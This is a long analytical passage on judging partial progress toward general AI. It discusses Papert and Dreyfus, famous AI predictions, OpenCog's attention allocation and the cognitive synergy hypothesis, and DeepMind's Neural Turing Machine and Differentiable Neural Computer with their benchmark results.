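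Mitchell's examples have turned out differently. Deep Blue's machinery contributed little to the systems that people now discuss as candidates for general intelligence. GPT-3's successors include GPT-5, which got full marks for reading comprehension, so the commentator who called GPT-3 a step toward general intelligence was at least partly right. Mitchell allowed for this possibility when she wrote that people still debated whether more layers and data would be enough or whether something more fundamental was missing.

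### Papert's reply to Dreyfus

Dreyfus had been attacking AI since 1965, and the angriest answer came from Papert. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) replied to Dreyfus's papers of 1965 and 1967, which argued that the field had stagnated after its early successes and could not go much further. Papert wrote before the general version of the first-step argument appeared, but several of his points bear on it.

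Papert's most serious charge was that Dreyfus took the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm could succeed. For example, checking every entry in a long list may take too long, but that doesn't mean computers can't find items in long lists. Papert thought that in much of his analysis, Dreyfus collected the difficulties that Simon and Newell reported for particular programs and declared them absolute obstacles for all programs. He also objected to yes-or-no questions such as "Can computers play chess?", because some computers played to some degree, and one of them had just beaten Dreyfus. Finally, he asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better, which Dreyfus had not considered.

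The history of neural networks supports Papert on capacity and on the failure of single algorithms, though he and Minsky misjudged multilayer networks a year later. His defence of Simon holds up less well. Papert called Simon's published papers models of "thoughtful self-criticism", which may be fair to the papers, but Simon had also promised machines that could do any human work by about 1980.

Papert also defended component research. He wrote that the pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes, whereas the engineers working on supersonic airliners could not build an aeroplane alone. A mature field divides into specific technical problems, and an outsider who judges each researcher by the intelligence of a finished machine mistakes this for stagnation. The weakness of the comparison is that aeroplanes already flew. An engineer who improves a wing knows what the wing is for and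 can measure the difference it makes to an aircraft, but nobody in 1968 had a generally intelligent machine on which to test a better part.

### Wishful mnemonics

Early steps look like more progress than they are partly because of the names researchers give them. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to show, and may mislead many people, above all himself. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding. One of his examples was GPS. He thought the name "General Problem Solver" had caused a lot of needless excitement, and proposed "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

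The same exercise works on today's modules. What engineers call attention computes a weighted average of the information at different positions in a text, with weights that depend on how well the positions match. What they call a memory is often a table of numbers that the network can read and write. "Our read-write table raised the score by four points" may be an excellent result, but whether the table brings a machine closer to remembering its user's project next week is a separate question. Calling the table "our memory module" makes it sound as if the higher score had already settled that question.

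A component with a bad name can still be useful, and weighted averaging has been very useful. Mitchell argues that words like these mislead the public and can unconsciously shape how experts think, even if they are meant only as shorthand and IBM's scientists know that Watson doesn't read as people do. She supports the claim about the public with good examples, such as an IBM executive who said that Watson could "read all of the health-care texts in the world in seconds". Her claim about experts is plausible, but she reports no experiment that tests it. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), which summarises a talk by Mitchell, adds that thinking in analogies is natural and, in her view, central to intelligence, so researchers can hardly give it up. But they can easily check an analogy by renaming the module.

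### How famous predictions turned out

Bad predictions like those quoted from Simon and the Navy are easy to collect. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) tried to study predictions more systematically in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They sorted predictions by type (timelines, scenarios, plans, and general statements about the field) and by method, from causal models to the judgement of non-experts, and then examined five famous cases.

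Two of the cases date from the period of GPS. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched the field, predicted a significant advance from one summer's work by a small, carefully chosen group. Armstrong and colleagues judged this prediction wildly inaccurate, but thought it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time because it came from the leading experts. They found Dreyfus "very prescient", although he was an outsider. *AI prediction case study 2*, by the same three researchers, classes his critique as a mixture of philosophical argument, non-expert judgement and the outside view, which means reasoning from similar cases. By every reasonable measure the Dartmouth group should have been a better guide than Dreyfus, but he was the better guide. Armstrong and colleagues added that Dreyfus might have changed the field for the better if he had been less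 antagonistic towards its researchers.

They also found that predictions of when AI would arrive were scattered, showed no sign of converging, and were much the same for experts and non-experts. Volunteers who checked the predictions in the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, however, did find them surprisingly good, although his own assessment of them was very inaccurate. Five famous cases cannot establish an error rate, because predictions become famous for being striking. The finding on timelines draws on a wider collection of predictions, so it is better evidence that a researcher's expertise in building a component does not carry over to predicting when general intelligence will arrive.

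Armstrong and colleagues recommend extracting a falsifiable statement from even the vaguest prediction. The claim "This memory module is a step towards general intelligence" is hard to refute. A developer who believes the claim might be willing to predict that, in 2030, assistants without such a module will still fail at week-long projects and assistants with one will finish most of them.

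## Attention allocation in OpenCog and the synergy argument

OpenCog is an open-source framework for building a general intelligence out of many cooperating components. Project leader Ben Goertzel and his colleagues have demonstrated some of these components one or two at a time. They have also argued that intermediate demonstrations may reveal very little, because a general intelligence could perform badly until nearly all its components are in place. If so, even developers who want to make falsifiable predictions about an unfinished system will struggle to do so.

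OpenCog stores its knowledge in a large network of nodes and links, called Atoms. A node might stand for "cat", and a link for the fact that cats are animals. Several components work on the network, including Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a reasoning engine, and MOSES, which evolves small programs by variation and selection. The network soon holds far more Atoms than these components can consider at each step, so another component, the Economic Attention Network (ECAN), directs them to the Atoms that seem worth processing. This differs from the attention mechanism in language models.

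### An economy of importance

In 2009, Ikle’, Pitt and colleagues, in *Economic Attention Networks*, described how ECAN works. Each Atom carries two numbers. Its short-term importance expresses how urgently the system should process it now, and its long-term importance how valuable it is to keep in memory. Both numbers are amounts of an artificial currency. The total in circulation stays the same unless the controller deliberately adds or withdraws some, so an Atom can gain importance only at the expense of other Atoms or of a central bank. The system repeats five operations:

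1. **Wages.** When PLN or another program finds an Atom useful, the central bank pays that Atom in both currencies.
2. **Rent.** Important Atoms pay currency back to the bank. An Atom with less than a twentieth of the recent maximum pays nothing, and above that level the rent rises with the logarithm of the Atom's importance. An Atom at the maximum is ten times as important as one at a tenth of it, but pays only log 20 / log 2, or about 4.3 times, as much.
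3. **Linking.** The Atoms with the highest short-term importance form the attentional focus. A "Hebbian" link between two Atoms records how likely one is to be in the focus when the other is, and ECAN strengthens the link when both are important at the same time.
4. **Spreading.** Atoms in the focus pass some of their short-term importance along these links.
5. **Forgetting.** ECAN deletes a fixed percentage of the links, starting with those of lowest long-term importance. A similar process can remove whole Atoms.

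Suppose the Atom for "kettle" has 100 units of short-term importance, a link of weight 0.6 to "tea" and a link of weight 0.2 to "steam". Suppose also that ECAN allows an Atom to transfer at most 40% of its importance. The weights add up to 0.8, twice the limit, so ECAN halves them. "Tea" receives 30 units, "steam" receives 10 and "kettle" keeps 60. If PLN has just drawn a useful conclusion about kettles, it is now more likely to select "tea" for inference.

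### Three tests of the attention module

Ikle’ and colleagues first tested ECAN as an associative memory, which recovers a whole pattern from a damaged copy. They imprinted a series of patterns of zeros and ones on the network, gave it noisy versions as cues, and counted how many patterns it could retrieve accurately. They compared it with the Hopfield network, a classic neural network that does the same job. ECAN's capacity was generally comparable to that of a Hopfield network with the same number of nodes and links, but only after they had tuned ECAN so that each memory fitted into the attentional focus.

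The researchers gave no figures and deferred the details to a later publication, so the claimed effect is supported only by their assertion. They proved that the importance values settle under suitable settings, but left for later the proof that they settle on the right pattern, which a memory requires. Using equal numbers of nodes and links was a good control, but it leaves open whether the Hopfield network was tuned as much. Matching an older design's performance is also no reason to prefer ECAN as a memory. The researchers wanted a single mechanism that would both serve as a memory and direct the other components, and this experiment tested ECAN only as a memory.

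Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues (2014), in *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation*, tested the use of attention allocation to guide inference in PLN. They used two standard problems from research on a rival method, Markov logic networks. The smaller problem was to estimate how likely several people were to get cancer, given who smoked and who was friends with whom. PLN put Edward's risk at 0.62 and Anna's at 0.50, against 0.75 and 0.65 for the rival method, and both ranked Edward first and Anna second. The larger problem was to sort research papers into subject categories using their authors and citations. Human raters agree on only 72% of those papers.

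Adding ECAN made little difference on either problem. The researchers called their results "more educational than successful" and suggested that the problems contained too little irrelevant information for attention to matter. They predicted that ECAN would help PLN find the useful facts if the system also knew many useless ones about the smokers.

Two years later, Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues tried this in *Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation* (2016). They added noise to the small problem in the form of random smokers, each with five random acquaintances, so twenty extra smokers brought a hundred extra people. PLN chose its premises according to their short-term importance. When it reached a surprising conclusion, such as that Bob smokes much more than the average person, it raised the importance of that conclusion,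 and ECAN spread some of the importance to related Atoms. In each cycle, PLN took five reasoning steps and ECAN one. Averaged over 100 runs, the number of cycles needed to reach the right conclusions stayed within about the same range as the noise increased. Without ECAN, PLN failed to reach them once there was appreciable noise, although in principle it would have succeeded given a huge amount of time.

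This is the best evidence for ECAN, partly because the researchers had said in advance where it would help. But the case for attributing the result to ECAN is weaker than it looks, because the baseline had no guidance, and almost any method of favouring promising premises should beat that when most premises are useless. A fairer baseline would favour surprising conclusions without using currencies, rent or spreading. The researchers also changed ECAN while working on this problem, by limiting the attentional focus to 30 Atoms, because a larger one had filled up with noise, and by keeping rent in balance with wages. Testing the improved version on a new problem would show whether it works beyond this example.

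The researchers called the problem a toy and said more work was needed to show the same effect on large, complex problems, so its transfer to those problems remained a hypothesis. The result's relevance to general intelligence depends on their theory that this kind of cooperation is critical to it. In the noisy problem, PLN alone finds nothing and ECAN alone cannot reason, so all of their joint success comes from the interaction between them. But the same is true of a chess program's search and the rule for which moves it tries first, and nobody treats that as evidence of progress toward general intelligence.

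### Ten components

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, offered an explanation for why such a project would have so little to show along the way. They began by observing that researchers can think of reasonable tests for a finished AGI, such as earning a university degree the way a human student does, but have no agreed test for being halfway there. For every intermediate test, such as making coffee in a strange house or answering questions about a story, some researchers think only a system well on the way to AGI could pass, while others expect a program built specially for the test to pass.

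According to the cognitive synergy hypothesis, human-level AGI depends intrinsically on several components helping one another. Goertzel and Wigmore illustrated this with a system that needs ten critical components. With all ten it reaches human level, with eight it is dramatically impaired, and with six or seven it may do hardly anything. The numbers were only illustrative. They expected many routes to AGI, perhaps including one that needs seven components and works very badly with only five of them, and they noted that no theorist had drawn up a list of ten.

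The hypothesis so far implies only that an unfinished system will be weak. To explain why tests mislead, Goertzel and Wigmore needed a stronger version, which they called tricky cognitive synergy. In this version, for any task there is also some system much simpler than any six of the ten components that does the task much better than those six can. They suggested that components that must cooperate may be harder to build than components that work alone, and may also have to be more complicated, since each must handle exchanges with many others as well as its own problems. This matched their experience with OpenCog, where fitting a process tightly to the others usually took more work than preparing a similar process for use on its own.

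A narrow program will therefore beat a partly built AGI on any intermediate test. Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that developers "shouldn't worry all that much about producing compelling intermediary results". Two thirds of an AGI may be no more useful than two thirds of a human brain, so a lack of impressive results does not necessarily mean that a project is on the wrong path.

They wrote that they had proved nothing and did not claim to know for sure. They also denied wanting to avoid testing their software, and said they would celebrate if somebody found a good measure of partial progress.

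### Where the argument is vulnerable

The tricky hypothesis comes close to assuming its conclusion. If a simpler program does better than the partial system on any given task, it follows almost immediately that narrow programs will win the tests. The evidence for that premise is the two plausible reasons and the experience of one project.

A system can also make visible progress while still losing to narrow programs. A child who learns chess will lose to a computer every year, but her teacher can still see that she plays better at ten than at eight. A project could likewise compare its system with last year's version. That comparison would fail to show progress only if, as in the ten-component picture, the sixth component adds almost nothing to the first five. The system would then neither beat its rivals nor improve much on its earlier version. In the extreme case, where every component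 is indispensable, no test of a smaller set would detect any gain.

The comparison with brain damage supports the synergy argument less than it seems to. Tom Michael, who works in neuropsychological assessment, commented on the post that he recognised synergy from brain-injured people. He explained that psychologists can reliably measure that someone has trouble planning, but cannot easily tell which underlying process is damaged. An injured brain can therefore still do enough for psychologists to test what it has lost.

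If we nevertheless accept the synergy argument, weak results are little evidence against a project. Suppose one project in ten is sound, and that halfway through, 95% of the sound projects and 99% of the others perform badly. A bad performance then lowers a project's chance of being sound only from 10% to 9.6%. These numbers are invented, but every version of the argument depends on the two percentages being nearly equal.

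The same reasoning undermines good results as evidence of progress. If components built to work alone are simpler and easier to make, then a component may perform excellently merely because its designers built it to work alone. ECAN's draw with the Hopfield network would not be evidence that ECAN will fit into a complete mind, and a team that discounts its failures on these grounds cannot present its successes as progress towards AGI. The team can still claim that a memory that retrieves its patterns has passed a check for gross faults, which is worth knowing before connecting it to nine other components.

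### A formal definition of synergy

Goertzel (2018), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, tried to make the central idea precise. He called a cognitive process stuck when it sees no likely, well-supported step that would bring the system much closer to its goals. For each pattern P that the system might reach, his formula multiplies four numbers:

stuckness = 1 − max over P of [g(P) × c(P) × e(P) × c′(P)]

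Here g(P) is how well P serves the goals, e(P) is the chance that the process will bring P about with the resources it has, and c(P) and c′(P) are the confidence in those two estimates, respectively. If the best available pattern scores 0.9 on all four, the stuckness is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

Two processes have cognitive synergy if, in many situations, exactly one of them is stuck. Goertzel's index of synergy is a weighted average of how often this happens at different degrees of stuckness. He conjectured that the best partners partly resemble each other, because processes that are too similar get stuck together and processes that are too different can't use each other's half-finished work. He also conjectured that translating a problem for the partner, solving it there and translating the answer back often takes much less computation than solving it directly. For example, suppose a reasoning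 engine would need 100 units of computation to establish that Bob is helpful, given that he is nice. If translating the problem for an evolutionary program takes 5 units, solving it there takes 20 and translating the answer back takes 5, using the evolutionary program saves 70 units.

When a process has too little information to choose its next Atom, ECAN helps it choose. The other processes in turn create new links along which ECAN can spread importance. Goertzel described his account of synergy within OpenCog as somewhat "hand-wavy" and as an early step. The paper contains definitions and conjectures but no measurements.

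The definition supports the ten-component picture less well than one might expect. Suppose process A is stuck in half of all situations and process B in the other half. Exactly one of them is stuck in any situation, so their synergy is as high as it can be. Yet each solves half of the problems alone and together they solve them all, so their separate contributions add up and the interaction is zero. A calculator and a spell-checker could also score well without exchanging anything. The index measures whether two processes fail at different times, so the evidence that they help each other has to come from the conjecture about detours.

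Performance does collapse on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps, and A has an independent 50% chance of getting stuck at each one. A alone finishes about one task in a thousand (0.5¹⁰), while A and B together finish them all. This supports Goertzel and Wigmore's expectation that an incomplete system will achieve almost nothing on demanding tasks. But A still completes half of the steps it attempts, so researchers could detect its partial ability by setting shorter tasks or by counting the steps it completes before it gets stuck.

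### What could refute the project

Finishing the system would be the most direct test. If the team named its ten components in advance, built them all and still had a system that could do hardly anything, the design would have failed. Without a fixed list, the team could always decide that an eleventh component was missing.

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who commented on the post, raised a difficulty that makes even this test uncertain. He was very sympathetic to the argument but thought the trickiness existed inside modules as well as between them. A small improvement in behaviour might then require a huge and perhaps unfindable change in the mechanism, so a team that adjusted its system step by step could get stuck without knowing why, even though a better design existed. Goertzel agreed that most of OpenCog's modules had some of this internal trickiness, but was more confident that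 careful analysis could find a design that works. If Loosemore is right, a complete system that performs badly might have the wrong components, or the right ones with a few wrong settings, and its builders could not easily tell which.

Loosemore himself proposed staying as close as possible to the design of the human mind, because evolution had already found a region where small changes have small effects. He also wanted tests to take a system's history into account. A robot that made coffee would interest him only if it had learned its skills, up to and including coffee-making. Goertzel replied that developers could cheat by programming in the finished ability and making it appear gradually.

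In the same discussion, Goertzel described a test that he thought might resist cheating. Several systems would have to learn a wide variety of tasks not announced in advance, so developers could not prepare a special program for each. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very poorly until they reached a critical level of completeness, then improve in one large jump, which he called the "AGI Sputnik Moment", and make steady progress after that.

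This is the most useful part of the exchange, because the prediction can fail. If a system improved gradually on such a test as its developers added components, the synergy hypothesis would be wrong about that system, and weak intermediate results would be much harder to excuse in other systems. A jump in performance would be weaker evidence for the hypothesis, since a single new component can also cause one. To tell whether synergy or a single component caused the jump, the developers would have to remove components, singly and in combination, and see whether performance collapsed.

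OpenCog's developers could test the synergy hypothesis on a smaller scale, long before anyone completes an AGI, by running a factorial experiment with, say, PLN, ECAN and MOSES on a range of problems they had not used for tuning. The hypothesis predicts a large positive interaction among the three. Merely additive gains would not refute a claim about ten components, but they would count against the theory that the design depends on. Goertzel accepted that researchers can measure progress within one approach if they already have some confidence in it, but he thought it was hard to find a measure that would convince people who did not share that confidence.

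### Scenarios as milestones

Goertzel also co-wrote a more optimistic proposal for measuring progress, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012). It presents a roadmap that grew out of a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee. The milestones are scenarios, each of which combines an environment with a range of tasks. In one, a system must learn video games that its developers have never seen, using only the picture, sound and controls. Others place a robot or virtual character in a preschool, take a system through the school reading curriculum, or send a robot into a stranger's house to make coffee.

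The roadmap also lists 14 areas of competence, including memory, planning, social interaction and actuation (moving and handling things). A good set of tasks for a scenario should cover them all. In one test of whether a system understands what others believe, Ben moves a red ball to a different box while Sam is out of the room, and the system must say where Sam thinks the ball is. To test a robot's episodic memory, an experimenter asks it about events that earned it unusually large or small rewards, which it should remember better than events at random times.

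Adams and colleagues suggested a rough scale. A system that performed well on tasks covering 25% of the areas, in several scenarios, could reasonably claim interesting progress. At 50% the progress would be very substantial, and at 90% the system would have almost reached general intelligence. They stressed that this was a qualitative judgement, and that their list of competences was probably neither necessary nor sufficient for general intelligence.

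The scale counts abilities, so it gives no credit for a component merely because it exists. Its weakness, as Goertzel and Wigmore would point out, is that developers could build a separate program for each task and add a switch that selects the right one. Adams and colleagues called this the "big switch statement" approach and hoped to discourage it by using broad families of tasks and unfamiliar environments. They also noted that many of the competences involve learning, so even the separate programs would need to be able to learn a great deal. They thought the coffee test in particular would be extremely difficult to cheat, but a year earlier Goertzel and Wigmore had listed it among the tests that many researchers suspected a narrow program could pass.

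If synergy is as strong as the ten-component picture implies, the scale would be of little use for most of a project, because the system would stay near zero and then pass 25%, 50% and 90% in quick succession. Adams and colleagues partly address this in their roadmap by allowing researchers to replace unsolved parts of a system with an approximation or a person. In their school scenario, hidden staff can recognise the speech and gestures in the classroom and pass the results to the system as symbols. A team with six of the ten components could then test them as if some of the other four existed. The method works best where components exchange finished results, such as a transcript of what the teacher said. It would be much harder for a person to stand in for ECAN, which has to update the importance of large numbers of Atoms after every few steps of reasoning.

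### OpenCog Hyperon in 2026

Developers are porting ECAN to Hyperon, the successor to the original OpenCog software. iCog Labs' *metta-attention* repository is for re-implementing the attention module in MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language. This work shows that developers still think the module is worth having, but it is not evidence that the module helps. A working port would let them repeat the 2014 and 2016 experiments with better baselines.

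Goertzel's public claims in 2026 concern the future of the field more than measured results from Hyperon. In *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, Goertzel (2026) expected assistants with "genuine cognitive architecture", including a long-term memory that develops an understanding of the user's goals. He forecast a steady accumulation of advances that year instead of one dramatic breakthrough. This forecast is compatible with the sudden jump he predicted in 2011, because the jump concerned how AGI programs would perform on a test of unfamiliar tasks, while the forecast concerned how useful AI would become in a single year. In May, in AGI Society's *AGI-26 Confirms Keynote Speakers and Expanded Lineup for San Francisco Conference* (2026), he said that serious AGI researchers understood that scaling up language models would not lead to full human-level AGI, and that major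 breakthroughs might be close. In an interview with Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he gave 2029 as his date for AGI.

That date makes his forecast testable, but reaching 2029 without AGI won't refute the synergy hypothesis, because the hypothesis includes no estimate of how long the missing components take to build.

The AGI Society, which Goertzel also leads, has assessed claims from outside its own tradition. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and assesses the model against tests that researchers had already proposed. Its evidence includes ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar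 games without instructions and is close to the test Goertzel described in 2011. This assessment does not contradict his argument, which was about measuring unfinished systems, because Huang and Brockman were describing a finished one.

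## Neural networks with an external memory, 2014 to 2018

OpenCog's designers wrote the rules by which their system stores and retrieves knowledge. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to have a neural network learn such rules. They attached an external memory to the network, which learned through training what to store there and how to retrieve it. Their two systems, the Neural Turing Machine of 2014 and the Differentiable Neural Computer of 2016, solved small problems that the standard network they were compared with could not solve. Press reports presented the second system as a step towards humanlike AI.

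### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a state, a fixed-length list of numbers that it updates after each item. A state of 256 numbers has to hold everything the network needs from its input, whether that is a ten-word sentence or a thousand-word story. Training is also difficult, because the influence of an early item on later states tends to fade to nothing or grow out of control.

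The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, eased the training problem. In its simplest form, it updates a stored value x like this:

x(t+1) = x(t) + g × i(t)

Here i(t) is the new input and g is a gate that the network opens or closes depending on the context. While g is 0, the stored value stays the same, however long the sequence. But an LSTM has a fixed number of stored values, and the number of weights grows with the square of that number, so doubling the stored values makes the network roughly four times as large.

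### The Neural Turing Machine

In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) used a neural network called the controller for processing and a separate table of numbers called the memory matrix for storage. Their matrix had 128 rows of 20 numbers, and rows can be added without adding weights to the network.

To read from the matrix, the controller produces a key k, which is as long as a row. The system compares the key with each row M(i) by cosine similarity, K, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average r of all the rows:

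w(i) = exp(β × K[k, M(i)]) / Σⱼ exp(β × K[k, M(j)])

r = Σᵢ w(i) × M(i)

The controller also sets β, which determines how strongly the best match dominates. Take a memory with three rows of two numbers, a key of (1, 0) and β = 5:

| Row | Contents | Similarity to the key | exp(5 × similarity) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 148.4 | 0.876 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.006 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 20.1 | 0.118 |

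The controller receives about (0.95, 0.10), which is mostly row 1 with a little of row 3. With β = 1, the weights would be 0.49, 0.18 and 0.33, and the controller would receive a blend of all three rows.

Writing takes two steps. The controller produces an erase vector e and an add vector a, and every row changes in proportion to its weight:

M(i) ← M(i) × (1 − w(i) × e) + w(i) × a

With the weights above, e = (1, 1) and a = (0, 1), row 1 changes from (1, 0) to about (0.12, 0.88). Row 3 shifts slightly, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.53, 0.82). An ordinary computer would change one row and leave the others alone. The write is deliberately spread across rows so that a small change in the key causes a small change in the result, which lets backpropagation calculate how to improve the controller. The controller can also step from one row to the next regardless of what the rows contain.

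In the copying test, the networks were given a series of random eight-bit patterns and had to reproduce it from memory. They trained on series of at most 20 patterns. The Neural Turing Machine then copied 50 patterns with very few mistakes. At 120, its main error was to repeat one pattern, which pushed all the later ones back by a step. The LSTM's copies got worse quickly beyond 20 patterns, although it had 1.35 million weights and the two versions of the Neural Turing Machine had only about 17,000 and 68,000. When Graves and colleagues inspected the memory, they found that the controller wrote each pattern to the next row, went back to the start and read the rows in order, much as a programmer would.

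The Neural Turing Machine also learned faster than the LSTM to output the item that followed a given one in a list. It came close to zero error within about 30,000 examples, while the LSTM had not after a million. In the sorting test, the networks received 20 patterns with a priority for each and had to return the top 16 in order. The Neural Turing Machine also did substantially better on this test, though one version needed eight read and write heads working in parallel. It failed at counting when it had to copy a series more than the ten times used in its training, because it kept copying but did not stop after the right number of copies.

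The copying and list tests support the attribution claim well, because the network with the memory performed better despite being much smaller. The sorting test is weaker support, because the networks were closer in size and one version of the Neural Turing Machine was larger than the LSTM. The inspection of the memory strengthens the case, because it shows that the memory did what the researchers credited it with doing.

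### The Differentiable Neural Computer

*Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC), which fixed three weaknesses of the earlier system. The earlier system could not stop blocks of stored data from overwriting one another, could not free rows it no longer needed, and lost track of the order of its entries when it jumped to another part of the memory. The DNC keeps a usage score for every row, directs new data to unused rows and can free a row after reading it. It also records the order of writing in a link matrix, whose entry L[i, j] is close to 1 if the DNC wrote to row i directly after row j. The controller can therefore follow its entries forwards or backwards.

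The researchers ran an ablation of the link matrix on the copying task, training each version 20 times. The versions with links learned a procedure that worked for longer series, while the version without them could not easily solve the task. The result is clear, but copying requires recovering items in order, which is the link matrix's purpose.

In the best-known demonstration, the researchers trained the differentiable neural computer (DNC) on random networks of points and connections, then gave it a list of 84 connections between stations in central London without retraining it. Given a starting station and the lines to take, it followed seven-step routes correctly 98.8% of the time. It found the shortest route between stations four steps apart only 55.3% of the time, even though the set-up let it choose only among connections that existed. On an invented family tree, it correctly identified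 relatives four steps away, such as a maternal great-uncle, in 81.8% of cases. The best LSTM the researchers found averaged 37% accuracy on the first lesson of the easiest of these tasks.

A short conventional program would find every shortest route on a map like the London Underground's. Scientific American's *Google's AI Reasons Its Way around the London Underground* explained that the achievement of the differentiable neural computer (DNC) was to find routes without predefined rules.

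The block puzzle tested planning on a three-by-three board with up to six numbered blocks. The DNC received up to ten goals, each made up of conditions such as "block 6 below block 2", and only afterwards learned which goal to carry out. In 20 training runs of each system, only the DNC completed the series of lessons. What it had stored just after receiving the goal predicted its first move with 89% accuracy, compared with 17% from the frequency of moves alone, so it had evidently chosen that move well before it could act.

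These results seem to have required both the memory and graded lessons. Training on the graph tasks and the puzzle began with easy lessons that gradually became harder, which Graves and colleagues found essential. The LSTM also received graded lessons but still failed.

### bAbI and the idea of a prerequisite

The DNC's third test was bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks from Facebook. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, designed each task to check one skill, as software testers check one function at a time. A simulation generates short stories about people who move around and pick things up. In one example, the story is "John is in the playground. John picked up the football." and the system must work out where the football is. Other tasks involve counting, simple deduction or finding a path. The stories use about 150 words and typically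 feature four people, six places and three objects.

Weston and colleagues postulated that any system capable of full text understanding and reasoning must be able to do all 20 tasks. They counted a task as passed at 95% accuracy after 1,000 training questions and called both numbers arbitrary.

A failure on such a test can be very useful. The test designers' own Memory Network, which looks up stored sentences to answer a question, scored 47% on yes/no questions, no better than guessing. They realised that its matching function could not relate a question, a fact and an answer at the same time, and a more flexible function raised the score to 100%. On questions about size, where the baseline was 50%, the same change alone added only 4 percentage points, while giving the network the order of neighbouring words alone added 24. Together the two changes added 45 points, 17 more than the sum of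 their separate gains.

Passing is much weaker evidence. Let U mean that a system is capable of full understanding. If passing really is a prerequisite, then P(pass | U) = 1, and Bayes' theorem gives:

P(U | fail) = 0 and P(U | pass) = P(U) / P(pass)

A failure settles the question, but a pass multiplies the probability by only 1/P(pass), so the probability doubles if half of all systems pass. As with the perceptron's cards, a pass is weaker evidence when more kinds of system can achieve it. Weston and colleagues accepted this asymmetry, writing that a learner that solves the tasks is "not necessarily close to full reasoning". They also wrote that a method that works on the tasks should prove useful on real data.

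Even a failure is conclusive only if the test is fair. The improved Memory Network failed at counting with 1,000 training questions but passed with 10,000, so it could learn to count but needed more examples. It failed at path finding even with 10,000.

The DNC trained on 10,000 questions per task, ten times the original limit. A single DNC trained on all 20 tasks together had an error rate of 3.8% and failed two tasks, while the best previous network trained this way had an error rate of 7.5% and failed six. Graves and colleagues chose this DNC from 20 training runs by its score on separate validation questions, which is a legitimate way to pick a network but doesn't show how well a typical run would do.

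### What other researchers found

Zhang, Yu and Zhou observed in *Structured Memory for Neural Turing Machines* (2015) that, even with a small memory, the Neural Turing Machine often but not always found a good solution in training. Its inventors had not released their code, and *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (2018) lists seven public attempts to rebuild the system. In three of them, training reportedly sometimes failed because a calculation no longer produced valid numbers. The paper's own version trained faster and more reliably, partly because the memory began with better initial values.

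The DNC also had flaws, two of which are visible in its equations. A search compares the key with a whole row of memory, including the part the controller is trying to find out. Releasing a row only marks it as free, so its old contents can still turn up in a search. *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness* (2019) corrected both flaws, which cut the average error on bAbI by 43% and made the results vary less between runs. The effect claim therefore holds for the best runs, and later engineering made such runs more common.

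The 2016 paper went further and described its tasks as "inaccessible to neural networks without external read–write memory". The LSTM was the only network without external memory in its main comparisons. The statement soon proved false for bAbI. The relation network of Santoro and colleagues (2017), which compares sentences in pairs and has no external memory, passed 18 of the 20 tasks, as many as the DNC. In 2018 Dehghani and colleagues passed all 20 with a variant of the transformer. The DNC's memory did cause its advantage over the LSTM, but other networks could solve the bAbI tasks without such a memory.

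Evidence of transfer to natural text is thin. Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018), in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*, remarked that the DNC was designed as a general problem solver but was hard to apply to new tasks. The same could be said of Newell and Simon's program. Franke and colleagues built a version of the DNC with a slimmer memory that reads text in both directions. It set a new record on bAbI and, without further adaptation, achieved "passable results" on questions about CNN news articles. Those results don't show how much the memory contributed. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) found that researchers had used the Neural Turing Machine only on simple algorithmic datasets, where training was slow and unstable.

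Simpler memory networks did somewhat better. According to Weston and colleagues, one that learned from questions and answers alone later performed well on some real-world tasks.

### Claims about reasoning and human-level AI

DeepMind's researchers were fairly restrained in public. In *Differentiable neural computers*, Wayne and Graves (2016) wrote that the field was only beginning to build networks that could "think slowly", meaning deliberate or reason using knowledge. The press was bolder: Science News ran the headline *AI system learns like a human, stores info like a computer*, and Scientific American called the technique "a step toward more humanlike AI". Scientific American also quoted the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had not worked on the system: "This extension is very important if we want to approach human-level AI." The same article noted that the technique had been shown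 to work only on artificial problems.

Jay McClelland, a cognitive scientist at Stanford who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told IEEE Spectrum that the DNC was like the papyrus on which Euclid wrote his *Elements*. He placed more importance on the slow learning that had enabled Euclid and earlier mathematicians to see what to write. The comparison is a little unfair, since the DNC also learned how to use its memory, but it shows the gap in the relevance claim, which is that a network can store and look up facts very well without being able to discover anything worth storing.

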